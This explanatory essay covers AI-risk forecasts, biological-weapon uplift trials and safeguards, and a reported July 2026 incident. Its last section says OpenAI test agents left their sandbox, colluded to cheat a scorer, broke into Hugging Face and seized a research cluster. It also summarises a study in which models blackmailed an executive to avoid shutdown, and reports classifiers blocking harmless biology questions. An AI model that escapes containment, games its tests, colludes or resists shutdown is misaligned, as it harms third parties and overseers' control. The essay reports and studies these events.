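In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, because sceptics can appeal to precedent but anyone who predicts a break with it needs a theory. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. The second reader has a point, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. But eleven people picked partly for their low estimates are a poor test of how persuasive an argument is.

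### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely, so Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each change of mind by the probability of the event that would cause it.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests frontier models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25 per cent chance and would become slightly less worried if it didn't happen. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to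 about 21.5.

That is disappointing, but arithmetic limits how much any crux could be expected to shift a forecaster's estimate. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1 per cent therefore cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of rising to 1 per cent, because a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

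The two sides also looked for different evidence. The sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters changing their minds, from new technologies capable of causing extinction, and from an AI system heavily influencing a democratic election. The concerned group cared more about war between major powers, which would raise its median estimate to 40 per cent, and about whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds, which would lower it to 6 per cent. Both sides partly relied on people they already trusted. The median person in either group would have learned nothing from several popular subjects of debate, including faster American economic growth and laws that require companies to test models before release.

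The two groups agreed far more about the next thousand years. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a halving of the population, a severe fall in human well-being or another such bad outcome over that period, the median sceptic gave 30 per cent and the median concerned participant 40. The institute had both widened the range of outcomes and lengthened the period, so these figures alone do not show which change brought the groups together. Answers to another question suggest that the longer period mattered more. Asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the sceptics still gave 1 per cent and the concerned group 32. The sceptics thought most of the danger was a long way off. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, while the concerned group expected this by 2045.

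### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Forecasters can agree that powerful AI is likely and still disagree about whether it will lead to disaster. Both groups in the collaboration gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, but their final estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI was defined as a commercial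 system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the price.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll in which 22.3 per cent of 103 AI researchers said AGI is already here. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, which required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

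The wording of a question can matter as much as the definition. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap.

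### Forecasts of harm

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The researchers were far from a consensus. As Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

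Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Worry did not produce agreement about policy either. When respondents were asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

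In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

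| Who gave the estimate | Outcome caused by AI | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Collaboration, concerned group (2023) | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Collaboration, sceptics (2023) | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI Impacts survey (2024) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 10% |
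| Panel experts, slow progress (2026) | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress (2026) | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

The rows measure different outcomes, so they do not form a trend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. The word "catastrophe" is even less precise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The median expert on the institute's panel gave at most 1 per cent for the same date, but the panel's question required the deaths of more than 800 million people, while the study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe.

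The old division between superforecasters and experts disappears for smaller harms. The panel's superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

In autumn 2026 some safety researchers gave much higher and more urgent estimates. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade was a personal view, and he later said that the risk from today's models was low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw "maybe 20%" within a year. His estimate covered much more than extinction, because it was the chance that AI would leave people unable to live normally, whether they were dead, enslaved or caught up in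 something like a major war. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade concedes that its sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

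Selection of this kind can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 per cent, ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. The autumn estimates are good evidence that some well-informed people are frightened, but they don't reliably show what well-informed people in general believe.

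### Whether the numbers mean anything

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many similar houses, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable records or an equally reliable theory for AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and expressing it as a number makes it look like a measurement. Hinton partly concedes this in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), where he calls 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

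Two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing with environmentalists about the end of the world published the essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They want people to examine how each catastrophe would happen. Their best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered extinction through greenhouse gases plausible because an AI might secretly make enough of them to overheat the planet. The writers ask why such an AI couldn't make more warheads instead. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, because a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be intolerable even if humanity survived.

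The usual reply is that refusing to give a probability does not avoid the need for one. A government that turns down a precaution acts as though the danger is too small to justify it, and one that adopts the precaution acts as though the danger is large enough. This is right, but the decision implies only that the probability lies above or below some threshold, and a government can get the threshold wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that policy should not depend on an exact figure, though a calculation can show when it does.

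### Weighing a precaution

A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than p × L × r, where p is the probability of the harm without the precaution, L is the loss if the harm happens, and r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

Suppose a sceptic and a worrier hold the final medians from the collaboration, 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, and both use a finite loss of $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of the world's economic output. This figure is too low for extinction because it puts no value on the lives themselves. A measure that removed 1 per cent of the risk would then be worth up to $12 billion to the sceptic (0.0012 × $1,000 trillion × 0.01) and up to $2 trillion to the worrier. The measures below, with their costs and effects, are invented.

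| Measure | Cost (C) | Risk removed (r) | Sceptic's limit | Worrier's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | $1 billion | 1% | $12 billion | $2 trillion |
| Better security at AI laboratories | $10 billion | 2% | $24 billion | $4 trillion |
| Long halt to training larger models | $5 trillion | 30% | $360 billion | $60 trillion |

Although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, both people should accept the tests and the security, because the costs are below the sceptic's limit. They disagree only about the halt. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. That is true of cheap measures, but a 25 per cent chance justifies spending 25 times as much, so it justifies some expensive measures that a 1 per cent chance does not.

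The sceptic may not need to consider extinction to justify the tests. The panel's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 per cent chance. If that event did $100 billion of damage, the tests would cover their cost by removing about 1.5 per cent of that risk.

Published forecasts are hard to use as values for p, however. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to restrict AI, and three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates for much the same reason. Anyone who uses such a forecast to argue that restrictions are unnecessary is relying on an estimate that already assumes them.

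The formula breaks down if L is infinite. Some people treat it that way, counting everyone who might ever be born as well as everyone alive. Any precaution with the slightest chance of working is then justified, whatever its price. The most confident sceptic in the collaboration initially put the probability at one in a billion. With the finite loss above, removing that risk entirely would be worth only $1 million, but with an infinite loss this person would have to accept the $5 trillion halt. The same reasoning would justify rushing to build superintelligence in the hope that it might prevent some other extinction.

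One way to avoid this problem is to rank measures against the same danger by how much risk each removes per dollar. Since p and L are the same for all of them, they don't affect the ranking. In the table, the tests rank first and the halt last. A government can use the ranking to decide which measures to take first, but not how many to take.

It also makes everything depend on r, which is usually a guess. If the halt removed 2 per cent of the risk instead of 30, the worrier's limit would fall to $4 trillion, and even the worrier should refuse the halt. If careful companies stopped and careless ones carried on, r could be negative. The study that IDM describes modelled cost-effective safeguards and found that they lowered all 24 risks but left five above 10 per cent. Nobody has yet seen the safeguards have those effects in practice. For smaller harms, people can sometimes measure part of r.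 Anthropic could count how many of the flaws it reported had been repaired, but how far those repairs reduced the risk of extinction is still a guess.

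## Biological weapons: what the trials found and what was prepared

Biology is the field where researchers have come closest to measuring how much AI adds to a catastrophic danger. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, worries about biological weapons more than any other misuse of AI because they could kill so many people and are so hard to defend against. One fear is that a chatbot could coach somebody with no training through making a known pathogen. Another is that AI could help a small group of trained scientists do work that now requires rare expertise, such as designing a new pathogen. Evidence about untrained people may be of little use in judging the second danger.

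Successful biological attacks have been extremely rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, explains that most people don't want to commit terrorism and that the few who do seldom have the expertise or resources. Amodei fears that anyone will soon be able to rent an AI system that has the expertise.

### Why uplift needs a comparison group

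David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, was chilled when a chatbot volunteered details of an attack he had not thought to ask about. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable anyone to do real harm. The answers could be as alarming as Relman found them without enabling harm, because an answer provides uplift only if the person would have done worse without it.

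Researchers give two groups the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and an AI model. The researchers treat the difference in results as the uplift from the model. They assign people at random because volunteers who chose to use AI might be more capable or motivated than the rest.

The early studies tested only planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described a RAND Corporation exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, and RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk. However, RAND had recruited only 15 teams of three, and Walsh (2024) warned against treating the result as conclusive.

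OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced it, but a study of 100 people could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI gave the biologists, but not the students, a special version of GPT-4 that never refused a dangerous question, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups' gains.

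### Safeguards adopted before the proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well short of a danger threshold. It also wanted to practice running them before they became essential. If later tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than feared, the company could relax them.

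The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers as the model works and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop people from extracting long chains of instructions, and accepts that they may let through isolated facts that anyone can look up. It also adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, or parameters, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that copying them out slowly would give staff time to notice.

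OpenAI followed in July 2025, classifying ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI uses that rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm by known methods. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but adopted the safeguards anyway. Google also strengthened its precautions that year, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

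Much of the burden of these precautions falls on legitimate users and is hard to measure. People who study viruses to prevent disease ask many of the same questions as people who might want to cause it. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderately to its computing costs and occasionally block harmless questions. By June 2026, some people were being blocked more than occasionally. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions caused Fable 5 to hand over to a weaker model. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), which tested how well AI retrieves routine data about viruses, reported that biosafety restrictions had ruled out newer Anthropic models for one of its evaluations.

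The usual argument for accepting this is that safeguards take months to develop. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below argued that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Early use also gives developers time to learn which harmless questions they are blocking. This is a good argument for building classifiers early, but a weaker one for setting them to block so much. Classifiers also offer little protection against open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

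### The laboratory trial

In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI could help novices with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

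The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course in using chatbots, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to find out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

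The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work, but the researchers did not find the large benefit that many experts had expected.

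The smaller measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell task, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users who succeeded generally did so sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, though people in that group still rarely got to the end.

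Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
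| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After the forecasters saw the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. They also agreed with each other more, unlike the people who had spent months arguing about extinction. Seeing the result probably helped, though the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

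### What the trial can and cannot rule out

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given how few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

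They therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. At 0.74, AI would reduce a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, and at 2.62 it would more than double that chance.

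The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial did not establish whether AI helped, though the statistical model gives about an 86 per cent chance that it helped at least slightly. The trial does make it very unlikely that mid-2025 AI models give a fivefold or tenfold uplift on a typical task. A tenfold uplift is the sort of effect people imagine when they worry about a chatbot turning an amateur into a virologist.

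For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated that novices with AI were 1.32 times as likely to succeed as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI, but the number could be as low as 46 or as high as 155. At the upper estimate, 89 more novices per 1,000 would succeed, though most would still fail. Whether that increase would matter depends on how many of the people trying meant to do harm, which no laboratory trial can measure.

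The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. A criminal would have to manage all of that, but could take longer than eight weeks, recruit somebody with experience, and practise using the AI at home, which the participants were not allowed to do.

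### Why written tests are more alarming

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biological problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is slightly above the top of the interval from the laboratory trial.

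On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, leading experts scored an average of 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own, so the novices would have scored far higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged.

These results are compatible with the laboratory trial, because an expert who writes a test question includes the relevant facts and the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what the problem is, describe it, and notice if the answer is wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model, and those who used the models most were no more successful at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably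 because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Sceptics think the need for hands-on skill is the main barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Scientists have to recognise why a delicate experiment failed and correct it next time, and much of what they know is "tacit knowledge", which is learned through practice and hard to write down. If lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle, improving written advice will not remove it.

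In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity group SecureBio, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but the judgement needed to solve an unfamiliar problem takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half the internet group managed the cell task, which experts had thought would be difficult without a teacher. But nearly everyone failed somewhere in the core sequence, so some barrier remained.

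Bad advice was part of the reason the models didn't help novices in the lab. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one step, which people could do entirely on a computer, participants chose which pieces of DNA to join and how. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as having requested the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 went into the final attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

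This weakens the claim that poor manual skill explains the whole result. It does not show that 41 per cent of the others would have succeeded with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models had done much less well on badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected only a little more, predicting that 7 per cent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

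Skilled people may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In a 2026 planning trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although the assessors thought that even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, with some success. These results make uplift for experts plausible, but nobody appears to have run a randomised laboratory trial of it. Such a trial would be much harder to organise than the novice trial, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of building a frontier model, but it took four people more than a year, and four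 new frontier models came out while it was running.

### The developers' judgements in 2026

No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published by November. The start-up Reflection has begun some, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for a small planning exercise. Plans by novices who used Reflection's Beam model scored lower than plans by novices who used Kimi K3, a rival already available. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would add little to the danger, but the exercise had no internet-only group, so it cannot show how much either model helped.

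Developers have therefore had to rely mostly on written tests, planning trials and expert opinion. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon of either kind capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one.

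Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but *Claude Fable 5* described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It has since released version 5.2.

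ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. The earlier definition covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard looks harder to reach. Some critics suspect the industry of exaggerating its products' power, but on this question a higher threshold lets Anthropic report less danger.

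### Defences that also work against natural outbreaks

Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and an attacker who can't make it might have to do the same. To screen an order, a company compares it with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Free software can do the comparison, so much of the expense is paying people to investigate suspicious orders.

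Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily since 2009, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. In 2024 the American government told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, before that policy had fully taken effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter in support of compulsory screening and record-keeping. Screening works best against organisms already on a list, so it offers less protection against the new weapons covered by CB-2.

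Monitoring can give early warning of an outbreak whatever its origin. People shed traces of many infections into sewage, often before they see a doctor, and laboratories can test the sewage of a whole city at once. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting funding for the American national wastewater programme, set up in 2020 to track Covid-19, from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Most wastewater programmes look for particular diseases. Genomic surveillance, in which laboratories read the genetic material in a sample, can also detect new variants and, if they read all of it, pathogens nobody was looking for. That costs more and produces a great deal of data to interpret.

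Protective equipment can help before scientists have identified a disease, because a good respirator filters out airborne particles whichever pathogen they carry. But it has to be stockpiled before the outbreak starts. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators last much longer than disposable masks. If they cost $30 each, a reserve for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement filters. For comparison, the forecasters feared roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion in 2028, which is an expected loss of $2 billion in that year alone, before counting natural outbreaks.

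Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by earlier standards. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funding body, wants to reduce this to 100 days and sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. Much of the time saved would have to come from doing research and preparing factories in advance. In August 2025, however, the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which developers can adapt quickly to a new virus.

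AI companies have offered to help. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises to give trusted researchers better access to its models and to support faster treatments, earlier warnings and better diagnosis. But a company cannot maintain a national stockpile or require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. In April 2026, as developers were tightening their safeguards, SFist reported that the Trump administration had scaled back some oversight and biodefence funding and left important federal posts unfilled.

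## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Biological weapons are mainly a danger of misuse. Evidence about loss of control was weaker until July 2026, because most of it came from scenarios researchers had invented. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

### Blackmail in invented companies

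In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email at an invented company and had instructions to promote American industry. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail much rarer but did not eliminate it.

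One obvious objection is that the scenario left the models few other choices. Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately restricted the options, and that placing the affair so close to the deadline might have made blackmail look like the next step in a story. It knew of no such case in real use. In July 2025 researchers at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compared such work to the 1970s experiments that claimed to teach apes language. The paper argued that researchers in both fields had read too much into striking anecdotes.

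When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the models were just playing along with an obvious test, although a model's written comments are an unreliable guide to how it arrived at an action. The study showed that models could resort to blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but gave little idea of how often they would do so outside a laboratory.

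### What happened in July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI was testing them with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It uses the results of such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and that OpenAI never meant to release.

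Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network reached staff on 19 July. The next day they traced the activity to the break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly admitted its part.

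METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI had intended each agent, meaning one run of a model on one task, to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

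The confirmed damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to its services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets the public uses. The company later counted about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also took full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a large group of linked computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The break-in was serious by the standards of computer security, but far smaller than any disaster the forecasting panel had considered.

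The investigators looked for a motive in the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours they had found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. OpenAI compares this to the racing boat that kept circling for points in 2016. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

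Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and took no part. One wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Agents often tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but the investigators rarely found signs that they were trying to deceive people.

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier warning signs or the takeover of its research cluster after 13 July. Their conclusion about motive is fairly strong because they took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, but they could say little about how the models had come to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent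 root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a fuller inquiry would need, including access to the models, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

### Loss of control or poor security

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the break-in as an early case of what he has long warned about. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could spread from computer networks to financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning we get.

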